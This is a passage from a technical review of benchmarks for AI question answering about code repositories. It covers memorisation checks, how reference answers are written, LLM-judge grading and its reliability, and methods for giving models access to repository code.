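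No one checked these questions by hand. The first automatic check flagged 61.6% of the tasks for minor discrepancies, and these tasks stayed in the benchmark. Some closed-book failures could therefore come from mistakes in the reference answers.

### Comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question posted after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

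Alebachew, Leary and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, used this to analyse scores on StackRepoQA, their dataset of 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about 134 Java projects. Each question has an accepted answer, which the asker marked as helpful. The team searched for the names of 420 active projects and found 233,175 candidate questions. They sampled seven to ten per project and dropped projects with fewer than seven. An experienced Java developer then judged that 249 of the questions were unrelated to the project whose name they contained, and the team labelled these and kept them as controls.

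Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, answered 482 questions from 49 projects, and the same two models scored the answers from 1 to 10. With direct prompting, Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Both drops are statistically significant.

Either memorisation or harder questions would produce such a drop. The cutoffs were in April and June 2024, and the data ends in April 2025. By then many developers were asking chatbots about routine problems, so the questions still posted on Stack Overflow may have been unusually difficult. Newer questions are also more likely to concern recent versions of a library.

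Showing Claude the repository added 0.41 points on questions from before the cutoff and 0.24 on later ones. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, the gain should have been larger on the later questions. Either those questions were harder or the retrieval system rarely found what Claude was missing.

Alebachew and colleagues also give five examples of answers that nearly matched the accepted ones word for word. In one, GPT-4o or Claude repeated the advice to replace Java's `int` with `Integer`. In another, about the testing tool WireMock, the answer included the phrase "Stateful Behaviour". These are weaker evidence of copying than they look, because swapping `int` for `Integer` is a standard fix, and "Stateful Behaviour" is a heading in WireMock's own manual, where a model could have learned it without seeing the thread. Five examples also can't show how often copying happened.

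The study also compared two ways of searching the code. File retrieval finds the five files or fragments whose text is most similar to the question. Graph retrieval uses a database of the project's classes, methods and fields, with links showing which methods call others and which classes extend others, and the model writes queries to follow those links. Claude, told to ignore what it already knew, scored 5.66 with files, 6.12 with the graph and 6.11 with both. On the unrelated questions, which served as controls, files and graph scored almost the same (5.46 and 5.49). This suggests that the graph helped by supplying relevant code and didn't just make answers sound better.

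All of these scores are below the 6.54 that Claude averaged on related questions with no code. Alebachew and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had memorised the threads. But an instruction to ignore prior knowledge may also suppress ordinary knowledge of Java, and a library's source code often doesn't explain how to use it. For example, one question is about an error that appeared when the asker's own program, built with the DropWizard framework, tried to write to a Cassandra database, and that program isn't in either project's repository.

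Claude reached 6.95 when it could use its own knowledge and both kinds of retrieval. In the same set-up, GPT-4o fell from 6.93 to about 5.2, so the study shows a benefit from retrieval only for Claude.

Dates are less reliable for repositories than for questions. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines 580 repositories created in late 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models it tests. A statistical test still found strong signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model. Chance alone would account for about 29 at the threshold used. New projects often reuse older code or documentation, which may already be in a model's training data.

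### Newer projects and disguised ones

In version 2 of SWE-QA, agents averaged 64.98 on the three SWE-bench-Live projects (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink) and 68.59 on the 12 older projects. Peng and colleagues write that less leakage may partly explain the lower average.

The scores for individual projects make this doubtful. The three newer additions scored between 64.5 and 65.9, while the older twelve ranged from 62.0 for pylint to 75.4 for Flask. Four of the twelve scored below Reflex. Three projects picked at random from the 15 would have an average this low about 7% of the time. The two highest-scoring projects, Flask and Requests, are also small, and leaving them out shrinks the gap to 2.5 points.

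Some of the added projects are old, too. SWE-bench-Live collects recent bug reports, but SWE-QA's questions are about the projects' code, and Conan and Streamlink have been public for about a decade. A better test would compare direct-prompting scores for the two groups. If memory helps with the older projects, the gap should be wider when the model can't see the repository than when it can.

Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a different check on the same three projects by disguising the repositories. Their software consistently replaces the project's own names, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the question, reorders functions within files and rewrites some code without changing what it does. On 144 SWE-QA questions, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's only from 72.97 to 72.42. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 3.95 points.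 DeepSeek took 43% more steps in the disguised repositories, which may explain why its score barely fell.

A model that relied on remembered names would do worse on code disguised this way. But the disguise could also lower scores by making the code confusing. `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database results, and it would slow down even a person who had never seen the original. To separate these explanations, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 bug-fixing tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make code harder to work with.

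This control is not decisive. On the older bug-fixing tasks, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. A similar loss on the new tasks would be four or five out of 19, which a few lucky runs could hide. The control also doesn't show that renaming is harmless for questions, where the whole task is to explain the code.

### Questions that stay private

A benchmark's makers can also write new questions and not publish them. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, released 124 questions about codebases. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written training data and runs benchmarks, has since had experts write 50 more. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists these results:

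| Model | 124 public questions | 50 new questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 44.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 43.3% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3% | 40.0% | 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.3% | 38.0% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.5% | 36.7% | 16.8 |

All five models did worse on the new questions, and DeepSeek went from first to last. This doesn't establish that DeepSeek had trained on the public set, because the new questions may be harder. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes how the company runs the public questions, but not how experts wrote the new ones or matched their difficulty. Mercor's additions to another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, were easier than the originals for several models. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 52.0% on the public questions and 61.0% on the new ones.

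The sample is also small. With 50 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way, so most of these drops could be due to chance. A difference in difficulty could also affect some models more than others. DeepSeek's result is a reason to investigate, but it could count as evidence of memorisation only if Mercor showed that the two sets are comparable.

Keeping the questions private prevents a model from learning the reference answers, but the model can still learn about the project if the repository is public.

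### A procedure for building a test

No single check distinguishes memory from guessing, hard questions and faulty ones. Someone building a new benchmark could combine them as follows.

1. Choose repositories that vary in fame and age, and include a private one if possible. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code review benchmark, uses material from a recent six-month window, penalises projects with many stars and excludes items that closely resemble known benchmarks. Check new repositories for code copied from older ones.

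2. Write more questions than needed. Remove wording that gives away points in the rubric, and make sure that someone who knows the project can tell which piece of code each question means.

3. Have a person answer each question using the repository, without seeing the reference answer. Fix or discard the question if the two answers disagree or the repository doesn't contain the answer. Do this before any filtering by difficulty, so that faulty questions don't pass as hard ones.

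4. Ask several models each question several times with no repository and no internet access. Grade the facts in the answers, and give no credit for clarity or for naming files.

5. Give the questions that models answered well to a good programmer who has never used the project, also without the repository. If the programmer succeeds, the question is guessable. If only the models succeed, they probably remember something. Drop both kinds from the main score, but keep them as a separate set for studying memory.

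6. Run the remaining questions again without the repository, using at least one model that had no part in the filter. Report these scores, because the runs used for filtering will make the gap look too large.

7. Divide the finished questions at random into a public set and a private one. Because the same people wrote both sets in the same way, a model that later does much better on the public set has probably seen it. Make the private set large enough to detect the difference that matters.

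8. Test every new model both with and without the repository, and publish both scores. A question that needed the repository in 2025 may not need it for a model trained in 2026.

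## Writing reference answers and grading free-text answers

Graders need a correct answer to compare against, and for most questions about a repository, someone has to write one. Benchmark makers have used three sources, each prone to its own kind of error: language model drafts corrected by experts, replies that developers accepted in public, and answers that experts wrote from scratch.

### Who writes the reference answer

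For SWE-QA, Peng and colleagues retrieved the code that seemed relevant to each question, and a language model and four experienced developers drafted an answer from it. Experts then checked every claim. Two of them answered each question independently, and a third joined in if they disagreed. The finished answers average 267 words, of which the corrections changed about 42, so most of the wording comes from the draft.

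Reviewers of a draft reference answer are more likely to catch a false statement than an omission. If the search missed an important file, the draft leaves it out, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing. A model that finds the file gets no credit for it. The model may even lose points, because the grading instructions suggest a lower relevance score for information that isn't in the reference answer, unless it is clearly relevant and accurate.

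The drafts also vary a lot in length, with reference answers averaging 76 words for Reflex and 508 for Conan. The instructions call for lower scores when an answer is much shorter or less detailed than the reference. Even so, agents scored about the same on Conan (64.5) as on Streamlink (64.6), where the reference answers average 86 words.

*RepoProbe* uses replies that developers accepted in GitHub discussions as its reference answers. The writer usually knows the project, and the reply helped somebody. But each reply is meant to solve one person's problem, so it may skip what the asker already knew or suggest only one of several working fixes. In a question about a project called Pulse, the accepted reply offered two solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 explained one of them at length, left out the other and scored 70%. If one solution was enough to fix the problem, the model lost points mostly because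 the person replying had chosen to include a second.

Software engineers themselves wrote the reference answers for the 124 questions released as Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA*. These answers average 1,524 words, nearly six times as long as SWE-QA's. The engineers also wrote the rubric criteria, which are statements that a good answer must satisfy. A judge marks each criterion yes or no. A separate team reviewed the tasks, and three more experts audited them. Raghavendra and colleagues removed a criterion if at least two of the three found it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

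Experts may ask for too much in an answer. After spending hours on a question, they can easily turn something they found along the way into a requirement that isn't in the question. Auditors should catch the worst cases, but a criterion stays in if only one of them objects.

The cheapest option is to leave out people altogether, as Zhang and colleagues did for Code-QA-Bench.

### Counting shared words

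CodeQA relied on word overlap, which could give a right answer and its opposite the same score even when the answers were three words long. Word overlap works even less well for longer answers, because there are more ways to say the same thing. If the reference is "The cache drops the oldest entry", the correct answer "Whatever went in first gets evicted" shares no words with it and scores 0. Recent benchmarks mostly use an LLM judge instead.

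### Scoring several qualities

Peng and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and scored the model's answer from 1 to 20 on each of correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence, for a total out of 100. It scored each answer five times, and a majority vote decided the score for each quality. The judge was not told which system wrote an answer, and it never graded its own answers.

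The table shows GPT-5.1's average scores without the repository and with two open-source harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

| Access | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repository | 9.62 | 7.37 | 16.23 | 16.86 | 11.33 | 61.41 |
| SWE-agent | 12.94 | 11.44 | 14.80 | 16.34 | 13.68 | 69.20 |
| OpenHands | 12.26 | 11.60 | 16.82 | 15.59 | 14.52 | 70.79 |

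Relevance and clarity account for more than half of the points scored without the repository (33.09 of 61.41). As in SWE-QA-Pro, these two criteria reward fluent writing. Correctness and completeness together contribute only 16.99 out of 40 points.

With OpenHands, those two scores rise from 42% to 60% of the available points, reaching 23.86 out of 40. The total rises only from 61.41 to 70.79 because relevance and clarity together fall slightly, so it understates how much the repository helped.

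The total can also put systems in the wrong order. SWE-agent's answers scored 24.38 for correctness and completeness, slightly above OpenHands' 23.86, but SWE-agent has a lower total because the judge found its answers less relevant. A developer who mainly wants correct and complete answers might reasonably prefer SWE-agent, though the difference is small.

Peng and colleagues tried to make the judge strict by writing in the prompt that scores from 16 to 20 should be rare and that it should choose the lower range when in doubt. GPT-5.1 still averaged 16.86 for clarity without the repository, so the judge either didn't follow the instructions or rated nearly every answer as exceptionally clear.

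For example, GPT-5.1 was asked how a test of glossary terms connects to the translation system in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The model described the general mechanism correctly but credited the work to the wrong component and missed the function that compares the terms. The answer got 5 for correctness and 4 for completeness. With GPT-5.1's average scores for the other three qualities, an answer like this would still total about 56 out of 100.

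Zhang and colleagues dropped clarity and reasoning for this reason and scored accuracy, completeness and specificity from 0 to 5. But specificity, which rewards naming files and functions, was nearly useless for comparing agents because every model averaged at least 4.78 once it could search the code.

### Checklists with points

Free-text answers are easier to grade when the judge already has a list of what they need to contain. For *RepoProbe*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted reply into a checklist of one to four facts, which together are worth 9 of the 10 points. The remaining point is for clarity and organisation. Some facts are scored all or nothing, while others allow partial credit, such as 4 points for a full explanation, 2 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one. The judge must write its reason before choosing one of the allowed scores.

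To test whether this helps, the team had the same judge grade three models' answers five times with the checklists and five times with SWE-QA's prompt. The standard deviation shows how much a model's average score varied between the five runs.

| Model | SWE-QA's prompt: score | Standard deviation | Checklist: score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3% | 2.9 | 76.3% | 1.7 |
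| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.4% | 3.5 | 71.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 3.3 | 65.6% | 2.4 |

The checklists gave steadier scores for all three models. *RepoProbe* reports that the checklists cut measurement error by more than half, which is true for Claude but not for GPT-5.2 (41%) or Gemini (27%). They also widened the gap between the best and worst models from 9.1 points to 10.7. Peng and colleagues take a vote among several verdicts, so SWE-QA's published scores should be steadier than this comparison suggests if the five runs here used one verdict each.

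Grading without a checklist can be inconsistent, as it was for the Pulse answer. One run of SWE-QA's prompt gave it 50% because a passage seemed to contradict the reference, and another gave it 90% because the same passage seemed to add useful detail. With the checklist, all five runs identified the same missing solution. In another case, GPT-5.2's answer scored 30% with the checklist and 80% in two runs without it. The feedback from one of those two runs was to add a specific example, and from the other that the answer was too long.

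Scores can be consistent and still be wrong. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread the accepted reply when it wrote the checklist, every later run will repeat the mistake. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and different weights could change which of two similar models ranks higher.

### All or nothing

Raghavendra and colleagues credit an answer only if it satisfies every criterion. The argument is that a developer may act on the explanation, and one missing condition can break the program. The task resolve rate is the share of tasks with an answer that meets this standard.

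One question is about why SimpleLogin, an email forwarding service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. The reference answer has three parts: the database allows two contacts to share a reply address, repeated messages to that address can go to different people, and a message that matches no contact follows another path. GPT-5.4 demonstrated the first two precisely with live data, but it failed because it never tried a message that matched no contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 67% of the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 33%. All three answers score zero, although they differ a great deal in usefulness.

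The arithmetic is harsh. There are 1,306 criteria for 124 questions, or about 10.5 each. If a model has the same chance *p* of satisfying each criterion, and the criteria are independent of one another, it resolves a typical question with probability

*p*^10.5.

| Chance on each criterion | Questions resolved |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 95% | 58% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that halves its errors, from 10% of criteria to 5%, therefore raises its resolve rate from 33% to 58%. Partial credit would show the same improvement as a gain of only five points, so the resolve rate is more sensitive to differences between good models. Under these assumptions, a model with a resolve rate of 40% would still satisfy about 92% of the criteria.

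Treating the criteria as independent is a simplification, because the criteria for one question concern the same code. A model that misunderstands how SimpleLogin stores contacts will probably fail several at once. Questions also differ in difficulty. If a model satisfies 99% of the criteria on half of the questions and 81% on the other half, it averages 90% but resolves about 50% of the questions, rather than the 33% that independence would predict, because its failures are concentrated in the hard half. In the extreme case, where a model satisfies either all the criteria for a question or none, satisfying 90% of the criteria means resolving 90% of the questions.

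*RepoProbe* reports both an average score with partial credit and the share of questions that got full marks, based on the same answers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 62.1% but got full marks on only 27.5% of the questions. GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average, 62.7%, but got full marks on only 26.0%. Which model is better depends on whether a nearly complete answer is useful to the reader.

### Answers that a program can check

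A question whose answer is a definite value doesn't need a judge. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, built a benchmark of such questions, RepoReason, from unit tests, which are short programs that developers write to run a piece of their code and check the result. The check is a line called an assertion, such as `assert len(cache) == 5`, which stops the test with an error unless the cache, a temporary store, holds five items. Li and colleagues blank out the value, and the model has to work it out.

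Here is a shortened example from cachetools, a Python library:

```
cache = self.Cache(maxsize=2)
cache.update({1: 1, 2: 2})
assert ___ == len(cache)
```

The first line creates a cache with room for two items, the second stores two items in it, and the third checks how many it holds. The answer is 2. The agent can read and search the library's code to confirm this, but it can't run anything. Most programmers could answer this item without opening cachetools.

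Models may have seen the original tests in training, complete with their values, so Li and colleagues changed them:

1. GPT-5.2 rewrites the test. It renames variables and alters the inputs but keeps the calls to the library. It also replaces each assertion with a command that prints the value.
2. A computer runs the rewritten test and records what it prints.
3. A language model puts the recorded values back into assertions in the style of the original.
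4. The test stays in only if it runs without errors, the new assertions pass and the original calls are still there.

For example, if the rewritten test stored five items in a cache with room for three, the program might print 3, and that would be the new answer. The language model can write an odd test, but it can't easily produce a wrong answer, because the answer comes from running the code.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove easy tests. They recorded which parts of the library each test used and gave it the score

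0.1 × files/4 + 0.2 × functions/15 + 0.5 × calls/30 + 0.2 × depth/4,

where depth is how far one function call leads to another. A test that uses two files and six functions, with 12 calls and a depth of two, scores 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.43. The cut-off was 0.30, which removed about 13% of the tests. They also dropped values that change from run to run, such as times, and assertions with many right answers, such as `x > 10`.

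The marking program ignores harmless differences such as the type of quotation mark. For SymPy, where the answer may be a formula, it subtracts the model's formula from the correct one and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. An answer of 2(*x* + 1) therefore counts as equal to 2*x* + 2.

The finished benchmark has 2,492 items from seven Python projects. GPT-5.2 sorted the items by difficulty. The table gives the percentage correct, and its last column weights each project equally.

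| Model | All items | Easy | Hard | SymPy | Average of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 61.0 | 74.0 | 41.7 | 45.2 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9 | 75.9 | 30.9 | 36.0 | 66.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.7 | 69.4 | 35.7 | 39.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.6 | 61.4 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 55.2 |

SymPy supplies 1,000 of the items, so the overall score largely measures performance on symbolic mathematics. GPT-5.2 is four points behind DeepSeek overall but less than one point behind when the projects count equally. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

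Because every item comes with a record of what the program did, Li and colleagues could look for the causes of failure. They traced back from each assertion to the code that affected its value and measured how much code there was to read, how many steps the program took, and how many separate inputs fed into the result. Accuracy fell as each of these rose. The number of inputs had the strongest correlation with failure, and for GPT-5.2 it was the only measure that still mattered after controlling for the other two. In one failure, a model asked to list routes of at most two steps through a small network built the network correctly but ignored the limit and returned routes of three and four steps.

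Li and colleagues overstate their results when they call the number of inputs the main bottleneck. The strongest correlation is −0.234, again for GPT-5.2, which means the number of inputs accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.234² ≈ 0.05) in whether the model gets an item right.

They also found that DeepSeek scored 73.15% on the original tests and 60.96% on the altered versions, and they attribute the drop to memorisation. That is plausible, though GPT-5.2's inputs may be harder to reason about than a developer's. They also report that DeepSeek passed the original and failed the altered version in 10.71% of cases. If both results covered the same items, this share would be at least as large as the 12.19-point drop. The figures must therefore come from different sets of items, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

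Grading answers with a program avoids disputes about wording, but it works for only a narrow range of questions. An answer such as 2 doesn't show whether the model followed the code or guessed, and a developer who wanted a value from a test would just run the test. *RepoProbe* also points out that working out such a value doesn't show that a model can explain how a project fits together or why a component behaves as it does.

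### How far to trust the judge

Researchers usually check an LLM judge's scores for explanations against human scores. Peng and colleagues had three professional software engineers score GPT-5.1's answers on the same five qualities, without telling them which access method had produced each answer. The engineers' average totals ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge's, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the agreement is high.

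The comparison with engineers is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because the paper reports only averages, not how often the engineers and the judge agreed about a particular answer. Almost anyone would expect agents with full access to the codebase to beat a model with none. A harder test would be whether the judge can tell two good models apart, but the engineers saw answers from only one.

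The engineers' average scores also differed from the judge's, mainly for OpenHands' answers. For answers written without the repository, the engineers gave an average of 16.27 out of 40 for correctness and completeness, close to the judge's 16.99. For OpenHands' answers, they gave 27.86, compared with the judge's 23.86. The gain was therefore 11.59 points by the engineers' scores and 6.87 by the judge's. The judge may have penalized answers too heavily for details that weren't in the reference answer, or the engineers may have been too easily impressed by long answers full of file names. To find out, someone would have to check the disputed claims against the code.

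Raghavendra and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly, one criterion at a time. They report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between model judges and people is scored from 0, for no better than chance, to 1, for perfect agreement. On 200 verdicts about answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, Opus 4.5 scored 0.88 as judge, GPT-5 scored 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.78, and the team chose Opus 4.5. These verdicts also cover the benchmark's test-writing and refactoring tasks, so they don't show how well the judge grades answers to questions alone. When Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to codebase questions five times each, it reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria.

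These are good figures for a single criterion, but an all-or-nothing score depends on every verdict being right. Suppose the judge and the human each mark 80% of criteria as satisfied. They would agree by chance 68% of the time, so a κ of 0.88 means they disagree on about 4% of criteria. With 10.5 criteria per question, about a third of answers would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements are independent. Many of those answers fail on other criteria anyway, so the effect on the resolve rate is smaller, but a nearly perfect answer can easily fail because of one debatable verdict.

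Switching to a different judge can change grades more than rerunning the same one. When three newer models graded the same answers, agreement between pairs (κ) ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend keeping to one version of the judge and comparing only scores from that version.

### The same questions under changing rules

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has used the 124 questions from SWE Atlas in its index of coding agents since May 2026. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists several changes in how it grades the answers.

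| 2026 | Grading |
|---|---|
| May | Partial credit based on the rubric |
| July | Pass or fail, with every criterion required |
| September | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, to match Scale AI's method |
| October | GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as judge, with five votes per criterion and 127 of the 1,306 criteria reworded |

The history doesn't include scores from before and after each change, so the effects have to come from other evidence.

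The move to pass-or-fail grading in July was probably the largest change. On *RepoProbe*, which has different questions and fewer criteria per question, the same change would lower Claude Opus 4.6's score from 62.1% to 27.5%. Because the codebase questions make up a third of the index, a drop of that size would lower an agent's overall score by more than 11 points even if its answers stayed the same.

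The October changes could raise or lower scores. The five votes may make little difference, since Opus 4.5 nearly always repeated its verdict, although GPT-6 Luna may be less consistent. Replacing the judge probably matters more. In the closest published comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed with a κ of 0.74. If both passed 80% of criteria, they would disagree on about 8% of them. That could reverse the result for many individual answers while barely changing the average score.

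Artificial Analysis reworded the 127 criteria to make the verdicts more consistent, which suggests that nearly a tenth of the experts' criteria were still ambiguous after the audits. If the ambiguous criteria are scattered at random, about two-thirds of the questions have at least one, so the rewording could affect far more than a tenth of the results.

The company renamed its version SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA in October and published the criteria and the judge's settings. Anyone who still has an agent's answers from June could regrade them under the new rules and measure the difference directly. Until someone does, a change in score between June and November is weak evidence of whether the agent got better.

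## Ways of giving a model access to the repository

Most repositories are too big to show a model all at once, so its answer depends on which parts it reads. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose those parts.

Suppose a program downloads weather reports, and its settings file contains the line `request_timeout = 30`. A new developer asks where this setting takes effect. Three pieces of code matter:

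```
# config.py
timeout = settings["request_timeout"]

# app.py
fetcher = Fetcher(limit=config.timeout)

# fetcher.py
def get(self, url):
    return download(url, give_up_after=self.limit)
```

`config.py` reads the setting and stores it as `timeout`. `app.py` passes the number to a `Fetcher` object, which stores it as `limit`. The setting takes effect in the last line of `fetcher.py`, where the program gives up on a download after that many seconds. The word "timeout" doesn't appear in `fetcher.py`.

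### Direct prompting

A model that receives only the question can answer that programs usually pass a timeout to the code that does the downloading. That is true here, but the model can't name `fetcher.py` unless the project was in its training data. The answer may sound equally confident whether or not it was.

Direct prompting costs almost nothing. In SWE-QA, it took an average of 94 input tokens and 63 output tokens per question.

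### The whole repository in the prompt

The opposite approach is to join all the files into one long text and put it before the question. The text includes `fetcher.py`, so no search is needed to find it, and the model can follow the number through its three names.

A model can be given the whole repository in its prompt only if the text fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line, an average repository in *RepoProbe* would need about 14 times that. Even the million tokens that some models accept would be too few. The user also pays for the entire repository with every question, and models tend to use long prompts less well than short ones.

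*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) includes 50 multiple-choice questions about code repositories among its 503 questions on long texts. Some later papers call these 50 questions "CodeQA", but they are unrelated to Liu and Wan's 2021 dataset. People wrote the questions about files they had read or used themselves. They had to revise a question if three models all got it right, or if a human reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. The median repository text has 167,000 words. Human experts with search tools chose the right option 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, but their median time was only 6.4 minutes.

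GPT-4o scored 56% with the repository text and 34% without it. GLM-4-Plus gained less, going from 38% without the text to 46% with it, and the small GLM-4-9B did worse with the text (28%) than without it (34%). Each question is worth two percentage points, so GLM-4-9B's drop is only three questions. Bai and colleagues cut out the middle of any text longer than 128,000 tokens, which must have affected at least half of the repositories.

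Giving a model more text did not always raise its score. Across all 503 questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved excerpts than with its full 128,000-token window, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the full window.

Readers also need to check which of these questions a score covers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports results on a filtered set that drops 40% of the repository questions, leaving 30.

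### Keeping the text outside the prompt

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way to work with texts too long for a model's context window. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes short programs that search the text, print parts of it or split it. Only the beginning of any long printout goes back into the prompt. The programs can also send pieces to another language model, which can do the same if the allowed depth is greater than one.

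For the weather program, the model could search for `request_timeout`, print the lines around it, and then search for `config.timeout`. It could also loop over every file and have a smaller model check whether the file uses the setting. This approach might miss the answer, because nothing in `fetcher.py` alone shows that `limit` holds the timeout.

The table gives the percentage of LongBench v2's repository questions that each method answered correctly. Compaction means summarising the text repeatedly as the context window fills up. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

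| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24 | 20 |
| Compaction | 58 | 50 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64 | 40 |
| Recursive method, no calls to other models | 58 | 66 |
| Recursive method, depth 1 | 62 | 56 |
| Recursive method, depth 2 | 66 | 54 |
| Recursive method, depth 3 | 58 | 44 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is. GPT-5's 24% is slightly worse than guessing, and the older GPT-4o scored 56% on the same questions when Bai and colleagues shortened the texts. Some texts exceeded GPT-5's length limit, and those runs probably counted as failures. The improvement from 24% to 62% therefore mostly reflects removing that limit.

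OpenCode is a fairer comparison because it also kept the text outside the prompt. With GPT-5, it scored 64%, one question short of the best recursive result. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1, went from 12% to 62% when the text moved from the prompt to a file. So there is good evidence that letting a model search the text helps, but little evidence that recursion helps with repository questions. With Qwen3-Coder, deeper recursion lowered the scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to syntax errors in the programs the model wrote.

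The recursive method averaged $0.11 per question with GPT-5 at depth 1, compared with $1.31 for compaction. With Qwen3-Coder, it cost $0.18 without calls to other models and $1.88 at depth 2.

### Retrieving similar pieces

In RAG, the search usually uses an embedding model, which turns each piece of the repository into a list of numbers so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question the same way and picks the pieces whose lists are closest to the question's.

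Peng and colleagues tested two ways of splitting the code for SWE-QA. One used sliding windows of 500 lines, each sharing 100 lines with the next, so that a short function cut off at the edge of one window appears whole in another. The other made each function its own piece. In both cases, the model received the ten closest pieces.

For the question about `request_timeout`, the search would probably return the settings file, `config.py`, and any tests or manual pages that mention timeouts. It might also find `fetcher.py`, since `give_up_after` is close in meaning to "timeout", but pieces that contain the word itself are more likely to rank high. Because the code is cut by function, `get` would also arrive without the code that sets `limit`, so the model couldn't determine which number `limit` holds.

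A more serious weakness of basic RAG is that it searches only once. After reading `config.py`, a person would know to look for `config.timeout` next, but the model has to answer from the results of the first search.

The search also returns ten pieces even when the answer is somewhere else, such as in another company's library. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) tried to fix this by returning nothing when the best match scored below a threshold. They tested this on 50 real issues whose causes lay outside the repository and 345 cases with files to find. The threshold lowered the overall success rate of all three search methods. A keyword method dropped from 49.9% to 29.4%, mostly because it now rejected many searches that had an answer.

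### Following calls and imports

Graph retrieval starts from a likely match and follows the links that a parser has recorded between files and functions. It can get from `config.py` to `app.py` through an import, and then to `fetcher.py` because `app.py` creates a `Fetcher`, even if `fetcher.py` shares no words with the question.

A graph of calls and imports shows that `app.py` creates a `Fetcher` but not that `limit` contains the timeout, so the model still has to read the code. If hundreds of files import `config.py`, the graph doesn't show which link to follow. A parser can also miss links when a program chooses which function to call only while running. Building the graph takes some computing, and it needs updating when the code changes, but searching it uses few or no model tokens.

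Graph retrieval beat file retrieval in StackRepoQA, but that test scored whole answers. Qin and Xie tested only the search step. Their 345 cases come from real development work, with records showing which files a developer needed. In 101 of them, the search starts from the error output of a failed test, and the task is to find the code that caused the failure. As in the timeout question, the visible words often point to the wrong file.

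The table shows the average percentage of the needed files that each method ranked in its top 20. BM25 is a standard keyword search, the two Qwen3 models are embedding models, and RepoMap uses file paths, names and links between files.

| Method | All 345 cases | 101 failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| RepoMap | 63.3 | 83.7 |

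RepoMap was best on failed tests, where the code's structure matters most. However, a quarter of the cases come from one project, Gin. When every project counts equally, RepoMap's overall result falls to 46.2%, slightly above BM25's 43.2%, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B leads with 63.4%.

Since the two kinds of search miss different files, Qin and Xie combined them by giving each file the score

1/(60 + rank in the first list) + 1/(60 + rank in the second list).

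A file ranked third by one method and tenth by the other scores 1/63 + 1/70 ≈ 0.030, while a file ranked first by one method and missing from the other list scores 1/61 ≈ 0.016. Combining Qwen3-Embedding-8B with RepoMap in this way found 88.0% of the files needed for failed tests.

After finding the right file, a model still has to find the relevant lines in it. The median file needed to answer a question had 515 lines. Where Qin and Xie marked the relevant lines, those lines typically made up about 5% of the file.

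### Agents that search and read

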